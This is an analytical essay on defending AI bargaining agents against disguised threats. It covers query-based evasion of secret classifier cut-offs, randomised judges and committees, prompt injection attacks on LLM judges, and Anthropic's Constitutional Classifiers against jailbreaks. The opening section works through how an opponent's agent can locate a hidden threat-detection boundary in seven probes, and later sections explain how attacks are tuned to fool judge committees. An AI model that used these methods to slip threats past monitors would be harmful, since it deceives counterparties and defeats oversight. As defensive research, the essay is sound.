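The search is much shorter when the opponent varies a single quantity. Suppose the supplier's agent demands a surcharge and says deliveries will otherwise run late by a number of hours it chooses between 0 and 100. The classifier treats short delays as ordinary slippage and labels the proposal a threat if the delay exceeds a secret cut-off of 62 hours. The agent tries the midpoint of the range, sees which side of the cut-off it fell on, and repeats this with the half that contains the cut-off.

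| Proposal | Delay (hours) | Label | Cut-off must lie between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | offer | 50 and 100 |
| 2 | 75 | threat | 50 and 75 |
| 3 | 62.5 | threat | 50 and 62.5 |
| 4 | 56.3 | offer | 56.3 and 62.5 |
| 5 | 59.4 | offer | 59.4 and 62.5 |
| 6 | 60.9 | offer | 60.9 and 62.5 |
| 7 | 61.7 | offer | 61.7 and 62.5 |

After seven answers the agent knows the cut-off to within an hour. In general, narrowing a range of width *G* to width *η* takes log₂(*G*/*η*) answers, rounded up. Here, log₂ 100 is about 6.6. Halving the remaining error takes only one more answer.

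With the same cost of 1 per proposal and penalty of 2 per detected threat, this search costs 11 in all, much less than the searches with a fixed chance of success described earlier. On average, half of the seven proposals would draw a penalty, so if a threat just below the cut-off is worth 100, the penalty would have to exceed about 27 to make the search unprofitable.

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extends the analysis to several quantities at once. Its results hold when either the set of flagged inputs or the set of passed inputs is convex, meaning that anything between two members of the set also belongs to it. For example, if the set of flagged proposals is convex and the classifier flags delays of 70 and 90 hours, it also flags a delay of 80. Learning the whole boundary can take exponentially many queries in the number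 of features, but when costs add up as in the formula above, finding an evading input whose cost is close to the minimum takes only polynomially many.

When the flagged set is convex, an opponent that can't get past the classifier by using its whole budget on any one feature can't do so by dividing the budget among several. It therefore has to test only two changes per feature, one up and one down, for each budget it considers. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010), the shorter conference version, puts the limit at 2*DL* queries for *D* features and *L* rounds of halving, or 280 queries for 20 features and seven rounds.

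The result depends on the cost function. Suppose the opponent's cost is the straight-line distance from its ideal proposal, so that many small changes cost less than one large one. Nelson and colleagues prove that finding a proposal within a factor of 1 + *ε* of the cheapest one that evades the classifier can then take at least *α*^((*D*−2)/2) queries, where *α* = (1 + *ε*)²/((1 + *ε*)² − 1). With 20 features and *ε* = 0.1, that is about 7 million queries. This gives the buyer limited reassurance, because opponents only need an evading proposal that earns more than their best honest offer. If they accept a cost √20 (about 4.5) times the minimum, they can again search efficiently.

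### What changes with free text

Convexity is plausible for numbers such as prices and delays, but two sentences have no obvious midpoint, so the limits on queries don't carry over to wording. The search could take longer than the theory suggests. It could also be shorter, because a language model's verdict may change with a trivial rewording, in which case proposals very close to the original threat would evade the classifier.

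The spammer also knew which features mattered, since the filter looked at words, whereas a supplier may have little idea what a language model responds to. The supplier knows what it loses by shortening a delay, but it is harder to judge what it loses by softening its wording, because a threat vague enough to pass the classifier may also be too vague to influence the buyer.

The theory also assumes that each verdict is accurate and immediate, but a buyer's agent may reply ambiguously or turn down a proposal for unrelated reasons. If the supplier misreads one answer in ten, the seven-step search goes wrong 52 per cent of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer reduces this to 18 per cent, but requires 21 proposals. Nelson and colleagues list noisy feedback among the obstacles to using their methods in real attacks, along with the need for each query to be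 a genuine message.

They also assume that the classifier does not change during the search. Lowd and Meek left open whether the knowledge needed to defeat a filter would still be useful after the filter was retrained. Nelson and colleagues point out that an opponent that tests small variations on its ideal attack makes its intentions easy to infer. A buyer who receives successive threats of 50, 75, 62.5 and 56.3 hours has good reason to be suspicious, even if two of the four pass the classifier. This suggests that the classifier should evaluate a counterparty's recent proposals together, though the counterparty could respond by spreading its tests over several accounts.

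### Credit scoring and the price of opacity

Spammers are hostile, but most people who face a classifier have ordinary reasons for wanting a good result. *Strategic Classification* models this as a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule, and a Contestant, who can spend money or effort to change the features the Jury sees. The Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features. The Contestant wants to be accepted without spending too much.

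Suppose a bank scores applicants from 0 to 100, and those with a true score of 60 or more will repay. Applicants can add up to 10 points with tricks that don't improve their ability to repay, such as holding extra credit cards. If the bank publishes a cut-off of 60, everyone with a true score of 50 or more can get a loan. If it publishes 70, only applicants with a true score of 60 or more can reach it, so the bank makes no mistakes, but good borrowers between 60 and 70 have to use the tricks too.

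A bank might hope to do even better by using the cut-off of 70 and keeping it secret. Ghalme and colleagues call such a bank the "optimistic firm" because it assumes applicants will guess the rule well enough to respond as if they knew it. The table shows the results when applicants guess less well than that.

| Cut-off that applicants expect | What they do | Good borrowers refused |
|---|---|---|
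| 70 (correct) | Those from 60 to 70 raise their scores to 70 | None |
| 69 | Those from 59 to 69 raise their scores to 69, and the rest do nothing | All from 60 to 70 |
| 75 | Those from 65 to 75 raise their scores to 75, and the rest do nothing | Those from 60 to 65 |

If applicants guess the cutoff one point too low, the bank loses every good borrower between 60 and 70. The bank's own rule has made many people aim for the same score, so a small error leaves them all just short.

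The price of opacity is the bank's error rate when applicants respond to their guess at the rule, minus its error rate when they respond to the true rule. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, it is 10 percentage points in the second row and 5 in the third. Ghalme and colleagues also give a condition under which it must be positive. Let *P* be the share of applicants whose result changes because the rule is secret, and let *e* be the bank's error rate with a published rule. At most *e* of these changes can correct the bank's mistakes, so at least *P* − *e* are new mistakes. The price of opacity is therefore at least *P* − 2*e*, which means secrecy must reduce accuracy if it changes the results of more than twice as many applicants as the published rule gets wrong. If the published rule's error rate is 4 per cent, that is more than 8 per cent of applicants.

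The researchers tested this on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. They simulated applicants who each inferred the rule from a sample of past decisions and adjusted six details of their request, such as the loan amount. When the samples were small, the price of opacity was about 9 percentage points, and roughly half of the creditworthy applicants were refused loans that they would have got under a published rule. "Creditworthy" here means having a good risk grade from Prosper itself. The price was still about 4 points when each applicant had seen 4,096 decisions. The researchers also give an artificial example in which the price is negative.

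One simulated borrower would have got a loan if she had reported her true details. Nearly all her contacts on the site had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her details and was refused too. An honest supplier's agent could make a similar mistake. It might add reassurances to a genuine offer of two-day delivery and make it look more like a disguised threat, or it might not make the offer at all. Ghalme and colleagues find that the usual guarantees hold again if the firm knows what applicants believe about its rule, but a firm that keeps its rule secret generally doesn't know this.

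### Applicants who remember old rules

Retraining a secret classifier causes a further problem because counterparties may keep responding to the old version. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study a decision-maker who revises the rule as applicants arrive one at a time. The applicants can't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones, in which each rule counts *γ* times as much as the one that replaced it. In the worst case, hiding the rule can multiply the number of mistakes by about *k*/(1 − *γ*), where *k* is the largest number of true profiles that applicants can disguise as the same false one.

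With *γ* = 0.9, the factor 1/(1 − *γ*) is 10. It arises because a decision-maker that has found the right rule has to use it for a while before applicants stop acting on the wrong ones, and it keeps making mistakes in the meantime. The factor *k* arises because an applicant with a slightly wrong idea of the rule may disguise himself even when he gains nothing by it. When the decision-maker wrongly rejects him, it can't tell which true profile it misjudged, so it learns less from the mistake.

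Shao and colleagues prove that each factor is unavoidable in some cases. But they consider only decision-makers who don't randomise, and they assume that some rule would classify everyone correctly if applicants knew it, which few people would expect for threats. The result is best read as a warning that a secret classifier may recover slowly after a correction.

### From applicants to hostile opponents

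Most of the harm these results describe falls on good applicants, so the results are a weaker case for publishing a threat classifier than they first appear. In Ghalme and colleagues' model, secrecy can turn an approval into a refusal, but never a refusal into an approval. For a threat classifier, this means that hiding a given boundary can stop some threats that would have evaded it and lose some good offers, but it can't let more threats through. The price of opacity is positive when the lost offers outnumber the threats stopped.

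A buyer may not want to count the two errors equally. Suppose that in a thousand proposals, secrecy stops 10 threats and loses 50 good offers, a net increase of 40 errors. If a missed threat harms the buyer six times as much as a lost offer, secrecy still helps the buyer, because it prevents harm equal to 60 lost offers and causes the loss of 50.

That calculation holds for applicants who make one attempt based on other people's results. A hostile opponent can make repeated queries of its own choosing. On the 100-hour scale, it would need about 200 randomly chosen past verdicts to locate the cut-off to within a one-hour range, but only seven verdicts on queries it chose itself. Opponents can also share what they learn. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), by Geary and Gouk, finds that concealing a fixed classifier stops being an advantage once the agents facing it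 pool their information. Secrecy may therefore mainly burden honest suppliers, who have little reason to test the classifier, while an opponent with much to gain makes the effort to find the cut-off.

### A public policy with a secret boundary

A spam filter blocks a message whether or not the sender has heard of it, but a policy of refusing threats deters only people who know about it. If the buyer keeps the whole arrangement secret, it still has to deal with every threat.

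The buyer could announce the policy and keep the exact boundary secret. This can deter open threats but does much less about borderline ones. Suppose a threat earns the supplier 100 if the buyer gives in and costs it 20 if the buyer refuses. Making the threat is worthwhile only if the supplier thinks the chance of detection is below 83 per cent. An open ultimatum that the classifier would catch 98 times in 100 loses the supplier about 18 on average, and the supplier can see this without knowing the boundary. A well-disguised threat with a 50 per cent chance of detection earns 40 on average, so the announcement does not deter it.

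Uncertainty about the boundary might itself discourage borderline threats. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, analyse partial disclosure to applicants. In one version, the institution publishes its scoring formula and a range for the cut-off, but not the exact cut-off. Applicants act only if they are sure to succeed, so they aim for the top of the range. Suppose a bank's real cut-off is 70 and it announces a range of 70 to 74. Applicants who can add 10 points now need a true score of 64 to be sure of passing, the same as if they knew the cut-off was 70 but could add only 6 points. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that keeping the cut-off secret always works like raising the cost of manipulation.

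For any given rule, more ambiguity makes good applicants work harder to be sure of passing. In experiments where the institution could also be vague about the formula, accuracy on US employment data stopped improving once ambiguity reached a moderate level.

The assumption that applicants want certainty is reasonable for someone preparing for an exam. It would also suit an employer who stays well away from the line the US Supreme Court drew in *Gissel*. It is much less plausible for a supplier who can gamble and try again because it loses little from a failed attempt. Hikri and Rosenfeld say their approach suits people who would rather invest effort than rely on favourable odds.

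A secret boundary also leads to more failed threats. A hostile supplier who knows the boundary stays just inside it, but one who has to guess will sometimes go too far, and the buyer will refuse. The supplier may then carry out the threat, which can leave the buyer worse off than giving in would have.

The buyer could reduce the burden on honest suppliers by publishing the baseline. It could announce that it compares every proposal with the delivery dates in the contract, and keep secret only how the classifier recognises disguised threats. A supplier with a genuine offer of faster delivery would then have little to guess. But a dishonest supplier would also know exactly which facts to misstate.

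Outsiders also need some reason to believe the classifier works. Surrogate goals have a similar problem, since an opponent that can inspect the agent can also practise on it. An independent tester could publish the share of threats the classifier catches while keeping its boundary secret. That figure is roughly what a potential threatener needs to know, though it would overstate how well the classifier catches disguised threats unless the tester had also searched for proposals that evade it.

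### What the agent's replies reveal

Language models may reveal their verdicts without being asked, as the reviewers in Smith and colleagues' experiment usually did when they rejected a request after a threat. An agent that quotes the offending phrase also shows the supplier what to change. A buyer's agent could instead give the same brief refusal to threats and poor offers. The supplier can get round this by including terms that the buyer would certainly accept in an honest offer. A refusal must then mean that the classifier flagged the proposal. But the supplier has to honour those terms whenever the proposal passes, which makes each query more expensive.

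Penalties are harder to reconcile with secrecy. If the buyer moves orders elsewhere after each detected threat, the supplier learns from the lost orders which threats the classifier caught. But the penalty discourages further threats only if the supplier can tell that a threat caused the loss.

A compromise is to settle penalties once a quarter and state only the total. In the example with the secret 62-hour cut-off, the supplier's agent could no longer use each answer to choose the next proposal. With seven proposals, it would do best to spread them evenly over the range, and the total would then place the cut-off within a band of 12.5 hours. It would need a third quarter to get within an hour. The delay helps only if the replies during the quarter don't reveal the verdicts, and an honest supplier would also wait months to learn that the classifier had been flagging its offers.

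## Random selection and committees of judges

The supplier needed only seven answers to find the secret 62-hour cut-off because they all came from the same classifier. A buyer with several judges can make its answers less useful to the supplier by picking a judge at random for each proposal, or by putting each proposal to all the judges and going with the majority. Both methods depend on the judges making different mistakes.

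### Choosing a judge at random

Suppose the buyer has two judges, and the supplier has found two disguises for its June threat, one that fools only judge 1 and one that fools only judge 2. If the supplier knows which judge will read the proposal, it uses the matching disguise and the threat always passes. If the buyer picks the judge by coin toss after the proposal arrives, the supplier has to choose a disguise before the toss, and the threat passes half the time.

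An even split is the buyer's best choice here. If it used judge 1 for 70 per cent of proposals, the supplier would always send disguise A and get through 70 per cent of the time. The buyer can also publish the split without losing anything, because knowing that a coin is fair doesn't help anyone predict the next toss. A secret cut-off, by contrast, loses its value once somebody finds it.

The protection weakens quickly if the supplier can try again. With three independent draws, the chance that at least one attempt passes is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. In the earlier formula, the success chance *p* is 0.5, so if each attempt costs 1, searching until one passes costs 2 + *F* on average, where *F* is the penalty for a detected threat. If a success is worth 100, the penalty must exceed 98 to make the search unprofitable. With ten judges and disguises that each fool only one of them, *p* falls to 0.1,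 the average cost rises to 10 + 9*F*, and a penalty above 10 is enough.

Choosing a judge at random deters a supplier more when disguising its threat requires a larger sacrifice. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and the supplier loses 60 by watering down its threat enough to disguise it. If it knows who the judge is, it still gains 40. If a coin toss picks between two judges and the disguise fools only one, the supplier expects to win 50, for a net loss of 10, so it doesn't use the disguise. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* calls this effect "deterrence", and it arises when the sacrifice needed to fool one classifier is between half the prize and the whole prize. If the supplier loses only 30, it still uses the disguise but gets through half as often, which the paper calls "dilution". Both effects also apply to honest applicants who need money or effort to present themselves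 well, so mixing classifiers improves accuracy only if it stops more bad applicants than good ones.

In the paper's experiments on three data sets, an even mixture of two decision trees was more accurate than the best single tree when gaming was moderately difficult. Adding more trees helped little. But each applicant in these experiments had only one attempt. A supplier that can resend the same disguised text only has to reword it once, and can then resend it until the random selection picks a classifier that misclassifies it.

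### A new draw each time or one draw per counterparty

The buyer could instead draw a judge once for each supplier and keep using that judge. The table shows the chance that at least one threat has passed after one, two or three attempts.

| Attempts | New draw each time | One draw, supplier has both disguises | One draw, supplier has one disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
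| 3 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.5 |

A supplier with both disguises does better when the judge is drawn only once. If disguise A fails, the supplier knows that B will work, and every threat passes from then on. If a new judge is drawn each time, half of its later threats still fail. A supplier with only one disguise does better with new draws, because it can resend the same text until the draw picks a judge that the disguise fools.

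The buyer can avoid both problems by drawing a judge afresh each time but having the agent keep refusing any demand that a judge has labelled a threat, however the supplier rewords it. The supplier's chance of success then stays at 0.5. But the agent has to recognise the same demand in different words, and false alarms become permanent. If a judge mislabels an honest supplier's offer of two-day delivery as a threat, the agent will keep refusing it even if the supplier explains it better.

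### An overrated defence

The best evidence on random selection comes from image classifiers, which an attacker can often fool by changing an image too slightly for people to notice. In 2020 Rafael Pinot and colleagues gave a game-theoretic argument for randomising. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) summarises the argument: for any deterministic classifier, some randomised classifier is more robust against an attacker who uses a fixed strategy. Roughly, this is because an attack tuned to one classifier is predictable, so the defender can train a second classifier to withstand that attack and use it some of the time.

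Pinot and colleagues built a randomised pair of classifiers and reported large gains. Dbouk and Shanbhag repeated the test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They measured robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier still gets right after an attacker alters them within a set limit. With one type of network, a single classifier scored 45.7 per cent and the randomised pair scored 61.1 per cent.

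The attack used in that test was flawed because it looked for a change that would raise the average error signal of the two classifiers, which amounts to attacking a blend of them that the defender never uses. The resulting image could fail to fool either classifier, even when another small change would have fooled one of them and so succeeded on half the draws. Dbouk and Shanbhag wrote an attack that takes the classifiers one at a time and keeps a change if it doesn't make the pair more accurate. This attack reduced the pair's robust accuracy to 40.7 per cent, below that of the single classifier. The same reversal occurred with all five types of network and on all four image collections they tried.

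A second result in the paper is more worrying for anyone choosing a set of judges. Dbouk and Shanbhag took three classifiers that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each withstood attacks aimed at the other two about 87 per cent of the time. Choosing among the three at random with equal probability gave a robust accuracy of 43.4 per cent under the old attack and 14.9 per cent under the new one. If at least one classifier had been right about every altered image, accuracy under the new attack could not have fallen below 33 per cent. For at least 55 per cent of the images, all three classifiers got the same altered version wrong. Attacks aimed at one classifier rarely fooled all three, but an attack aimed at all three did so easily.

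### When randomising helps

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, work out exactly when a random choice between two classifiers beats the better one. Applied to judges, let *η*₁ and *η*₂ be the shares of threats for which the opponent can find a disguise that fools judge 1 and judge 2 respectively. Let *q* be the share for which it can fool either judge, but never both with the same disguise. Randomising helps if and only if

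*q* > |*η*₁ − *η*₂|,

and an even split then lets through a share (*η*₁ + *η*₂ − *q*)/2 of the threats.

Suppose the opponent can fool judge 1 on 40 per cent of threats and judge 2 on 50 per cent. If *q* is 30 per cent, an even split lets through 30 per cent of threats, which is better than using judge 1 alone. If *q* is only 6 per cent, the even split lets through 42 per cent, and the buyer should use judge 1 for everything. An uneven split is never better than both the even split and judge 1 alone. Pinot and colleagues used the stronger classifier about 90 per cent of the time and one that an attacker could always fool for the rest. By the theorem, that split cannot be the uniquely best choice.

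If ten judges share no weaknesses and an opponent can fool each of them on 40 per cent of threats, choosing a judge at random could in principle let through only 4 per cent. Actual gains have been much smaller, because an attack that fools one classifier often fools others. When Dbouk and Shanbhag trained classifiers to be chosen at random, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 42.0 per cent with one small network to 47.4 per cent with five. With four networks, random choice was about as robust as running all four and combining their outputs, with a quarter of the computation.

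A defender can also randomise the input. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, add random noise to each image before classifying it, which provably limits how much a small change to the image can alter the probability of each label. Written proposals have no obvious equivalent. A buyer could have a model randomly paraphrase each proposal before judging it, but the paraphrase might turn a warning into a threat.

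### Whether to reveal the draw

The coin toss protects the buyer only if it comes after the supplier has chosen its wording. But Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, find that a decision-maker can do better by drawing the rule first and announcing it. In their model, applicants arrive one at a time, and each can switch to at most Δ other profiles. If the decision-maker draws the rule after the applicant has responded, an adversary who picks the applicants can force roughly Δ/2 times as many mistakes as the best fixed rule would make (Δ/4 in another version of the model). If the applicant sees the drawn rule before responding, the decision-maker's average number of mistakes per applicant approaches that of the best fixed rule.

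Hiding the draw hurts honest suppliers, much as an opaque rule does, because they adapt to the rules too. Suppose there are ten possible rules, and each accepts a different document as proof that an offer is genuine. An honest supplier can attach only one document. If it knows which rule applies, it attaches the right one and passes. If the buyer draws the rule at random after the offer is submitted, the supplier has a one in ten chance of passing.

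This result is compatible with the case for a hidden draw because the two use different benchmarks. Ahmadi and colleagues guarantee performance close to that of the best fixed rule. In the example with disguises A and B, the supplier can fool either judge whenever it knows which one to expect, so the best fixed rule misses every threat and matching it gives no protection. A hidden draw stops half the threats. The buyer should hide the draw if every judge has weaknesses that the supplier knows. It has more reason to reveal the draw if the main problem is that honest suppliers fail to show that their offers are genuine.

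### Majority votes

A committee reads every proposal with several judges and adopts the majority's label. Suppose a disguised threat has a 40 per cent chance of fooling each of five judges, independently of the others. It passes if it fools three, four or all five:

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32.

If the judges' errors are perfectly correlated, they all make the same mistakes, and the threat passes 40 per cent of the time, as it would with one judge. The next table shows how the result depends on the quality of the judges.

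| Chance of fooling each judge | Five independent judges | Seven independent judges | Any number, perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 3% | 20% |
| 40% | 32% | 29% | 40% |
| 60% | 68% | 71% | 60% |

Under the Condorcet jury theorem, adding independent voters makes a majority more reliable if each voter is right more than half the time. It makes the majority less reliable if each voter is usually wrong, so a committee of weak judges can be less reliable than one weak judge.

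A disguise that fools *k* out of *M* judges gets past a judge drawn at random with probability *k*/*M*, but gets past a committee every time if *k* is more than half of *M* and never otherwise. With five judges, a disguise that fools two of them gets past a randomly drawn judge 40 per cent of the time but never gets past the committee. One that fools three gets past a randomly drawn judge 60 per cent of the time and the committee every time, so the supplier can reuse it indefinitely. A committee is therefore the better choice when most disguises fool only a minority of the judges.

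### Committees of language models

The most direct measurements concern prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the judge inside the text it is assessing. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) tested four such attacks on five language models that graded answers and code. An attack counted as successful if it moved a score by at least two points or reversed a comparison. The strongest attack, an automated search guided by the judge's responses, had success rates ranging from 42.9 per cent against Claude 3 Opus to 73.8 per cent against Gemma 3 4B.

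That attack succeeded 26.8 per cent of the time against committees of five models from different families, and 19.3 per cent against committees of seven. The other three attacks succeeded less often, at rates of 15 to 23 per cent against five models and 10 to 16 per cent against seven. Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), gives a success rate of 39.4 per cent for the strongest attack against committees of three.

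The thesis reports that committees of five to seven judges improved results by 47 to 55 percentage points, but that compares them with the weakest single judge. Compared with the best single judge, the gain is 16 to 24 points. The committee of three was only 3.5 points better than Claude 3 Opus alone, which is within the margin of error. A buyer that already has one strong judge would therefore gain much less than 47 to 55 points from a committee, while paying for five or seven model calls per proposal.

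Part of the gain from the larger committee may also come from its voting rule. Maloyan and Namiot required at least 60 per cent agreement for a decision. Three votes out of five meet that requirement, but four out of seven don't, so a committee of seven needs five votes.

If the five models had voted together and erred independently at their single-judge rates, the strongest attack would have won the vote about 66 per cent of the time. The measured rate was much lower, which suggests that most committee members faced an attack tuned to some other model. Maloyan gives a similar explanation, that an attack tailored to one model only partly transfers to others, so the rest can outvote the one it fools. In the 2025 experiments, attacks transferred between models with downloadable weights 50 to 63 per cent of the time, but from those models to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus only 22 to 35 per cent of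 the time.

This explanation makes the committee figures less reassuring, because an opponent that gets feedback from the whole committee would have no reason to tune its attack to one member. The image classifiers that Dbouk and Shanbhag tested also withstood attacks aimed at one another, but failed together when an attack targeted all of them.

Maloyan and Namiot report that mixed committees were significantly more robust than committees with one architecture. In the thesis, preliminary experiments with single-family committees gave a substantially smaller gain. Maloyan attributes the difference to correlated errors but doesn't quantify it, and says that doing so needs a separate study. The models tested are old by the standards of late 2026, so the exact rates matter less than the comparison between committees and single judges.

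### One model with several prompts

Committees may gain diversity from different prompt templates, the standing instructions that tell a model how to judge, as well as from different models. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared templates in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, using a testing framework they built called RobustJudge. The models had to choose the better of two translations, and an attacker had added misleading text to the worse one. The table shows how often four models chose the worse translation under one of the attacks.

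| Judge | Vanilla template | Arena-Hard template | Google Vertex template | Optimised template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 12.9% | 3.3% | 7.1% | 14.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.0% | 39.2% | 27.5% | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5% | 96.3% | 49.2% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7% | 0.0% | 73.3% | 1.7% |

Changing only the template moved Mistral's failure rate from 37.5 to 96.3 per cent and Llama's from 6.7 to 73.3 per cent. No existing template was best for every model, and the one with which Mistral did very badly made Llama immune to this attack. Li and colleagues optimised a template by changing one part of the prompt at a time. It did well overall, but under this attack it was the worst of the four for OpenChat, the model they had used to develop it.

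Llama made no errors with the Arena-Hard template, so every attack that worked on it with the Google Vertex template failed with Arena-Hard. A buyer might therefore get useful diversity by running one model with two prompts, at least against this attack. This can't be relied on, however, because Mistral's failure rates with the vanilla and Arena-Hard templates add up to 134 per cent, so at least 34 per cent of the comparisons went wrong with both.

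The attack in the table followed a fixed pattern and didn't adapt to the template. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't cover attackers who know the defence. Prompt injection also differs from disguising a threat, since a proposal that blames an invented shortage contains no instructions to the judge. The results show how much irrelevant wording can change a judge's verdict, but not how often a disguised threat would pass.

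### Vetoes and false alarms

A cautious buyer could let any single judge veto a proposal. A threat would then have to fool every judge, but false alarms would become more common with each added judge, because an honest offer would have to satisfy them all. Suppose each judge misses 40 per cent of threats and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest offers, and all errors are independent. The last column assumes 1,000 proposals, ten of them threats.

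| Rule | Threats that pass | Honest offers flagged | Honest offers flagged per 1,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 40% | 5% | 50 |
| Three of five must flag | 32% | 0.1% | 1 |
| Two of five must flag | 9% | 2.3% | 22 |
| Any of five may veto | 1% | 23% | 224 |

With a veto, the buyer catches nearly all ten threats but turns away 224 honest offers. One judge would catch six threats and flag 50 honest offers. Requiring two flags catches more threats than one judge and flags fewer honest offers, which would be a sensible compromise for many buyers. The majority rule's main advantage in this example is that it almost eliminates false alarms, but it misses nearly as many threats as a single judge.

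Assuming that the judges err independently makes every committee rule look better than it is. If the judges share blind spots, more threats pass, and a veto can't stop a threat that none of them recognises. If their false alarms are correlated, though, a veto rejects fewer honest offers, because the same offers trigger several judges at once.

Even a simple majority can be too strict when honest suppliers adapt their proposals. In the example with ten rules and ten documents, each document satisfies only one rule, so a majority of the rules rejects every proposal. But any single rule, announced in advance, would have let the honest supplier through. Ahmadi and colleagues use a case like this to show that a learner who follows the majority can keep making the same mistake forever. They instead accept a proposal when at least one in Δ + 2 of the rules accept it, which would be one in twelve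 here. A buyer worried about disguised threats could hardly adopt that threshold, since a supplier would need to fool only one judge in twelve.

### The cost of finding a shared blind spot

A disguise that fools every judge will pass whether one judge is drawn at random or a committee votes, so neither method can reduce the pass rate below the share of disguises that fool them all. Suppose a disguise has a 20 per cent chance of fooling each of five judges, who decide by majority vote. If their errors are independent, the committee passes about 6 per cent of disguised threats. If half of each judge's errors come from blind spots that all five share, it passes 11 per cent. Adding two more judges with the same blind spots reduces this only to 10.4 per cent, and adding still more cannot bring it below 10 per cent.

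An invented shortage is the extreme case, because no judge can detect it from the message alone. A judge with access to the supplier's stock records might detect it, but the other judges could outvote it under majority rule, so the buyer should let the judge with the records decide whether the shortage is real.

When blind spots are rarer, private copies of the judges help an opponent against a committee just as a private copy helps against a single classifier. Suppose one disguise in a hundred fools all the judges, each attempt costs 1, and each detected threat carries a penalty of 2. Finding a disguise that works then costs 298 on average. With private copies that test each disguise for 0.01, it costs only 1 on average.

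If a buyer builds its committee from publicly available models, opponents can build the same committee. Maloyan's strongest attack, which had a budget of 1,000 model calls, would be far easier to run on that copy than through real proposals. Adding a judge that outsiders can't query would force opponents to rely on disguises developed against other models to fool it. The lower transfer rates to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus suggest that these disguises would often fail.

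The buyer can estimate how common shared blind spots are only by looking for them. The tester should search for disguises that fool all the judges at once, and record how many attempts each one takes to find. Testing whether a disguise that fools one judge also fools the others takes little effort, but it would have made the three image classifiers look safe.

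## Escalating suspicious messages: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

A committee gives every proposal several verdicts, although most are plainly harmless. A buyer could instead run one check that takes little compute on every proposal and send only the suspicious ones to a better judge. Anthropic protects its Claude models this way and has published how many attempts and hours people needed to get past the system.

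The attacks here are jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give help its developer wants it to refuse. Anthropic worried most about help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and especially about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in one of these areas.

### Training from a list of rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a method of the same name. The developers start with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content is allowed. For example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. A language model generates many examples of both allowed and forbidden prompts and replies, and the developers train classifiers on these synthetic examples. They also add altered copies of the examples and a large stock of harmless text, which limits false alarms. If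 the policy changes, they can edit the rules and generate new examples.

A buyer could do the same for threats, but its constitution would have to name a baseline, such as the delivery dates in the contract. A model could then write thousands of pairs, each matching a threat, such as a surcharge to avoid late delivery, with an ordinary offer, such as a fee for two-day delivery. Each label would follow from how the model wrote the example, which would avoid some of the disagreement among Smith and colleagues' annotators. The classifier would still learn only from the kinds of disguise that the model happened to write.

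According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. It also raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent and the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

### Judging a reply together with its prompt

The first version used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could make the prompt and the reply each look harmless unless they were read together. They replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then keeps checking the reply in the context of the prompt as the model writes it.

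The disguises made the model less useful to attackers, much as softening a threat makes it less useful to a supplier. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2 per cent on a test of graduate-level science, but only 49 per cent under one disguise and 32.3 per cent under another. The difference between the two disguises is a concern because an attacker can try many and keep the one that lowers performance least.

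A bargaining agent could use two checks modeled on the exchange classifier. First, the threat classifier could read each proposal together with the contract and earlier messages, since a supplier might split a threat by mentioning late deliveries on Monday and a surcharge on Thursday. Second, it could read the agent's draft reply before it is sent. If the draft accepts a surcharge "to avoid any disruption", it may reveal a threat that was hard to see in the proposal. No published work appears to have tested this second check on threats.

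### Why the first stage can raise many false alarms

The exchange classifier cost 50 per cent more to run than the old pair. To save money, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of a larger one. In this arrangement, called a cascade, the small classifier reads every exchange and the large one reads only those that the small one flags. An escalated exchange always gets a verdict, unlike one on which a classifier abstains. Anthropic compares escalation to referring a request to a manager.

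A false alarm at the first stage leads to a second reading, not a refusal, so many false alarms are tolerable there. Suppose a buyer receives 1,000 proposals, ten of them threats. The first-stage classifier flags 95 per cent of the threats and 10 per cent of the honest offers. Flagged proposals go to a more accurate judge, which catches 90 per cent of the threats it receives and wrongly refuses 2 per cent of the honest offers. Each proposal costs 1 unit to classify and 30 units to judge.

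| Arrangement | Threats stopped | Honest offers refused | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse whatever the cheap classifier flags | 9.5 | 99 | 1,000 |
| Escalate whatever the cheap classifier flags | 8.6 | 2 | 4,255 |
| Send everything to the better judge | 9.0 | 20 | 30,000 |

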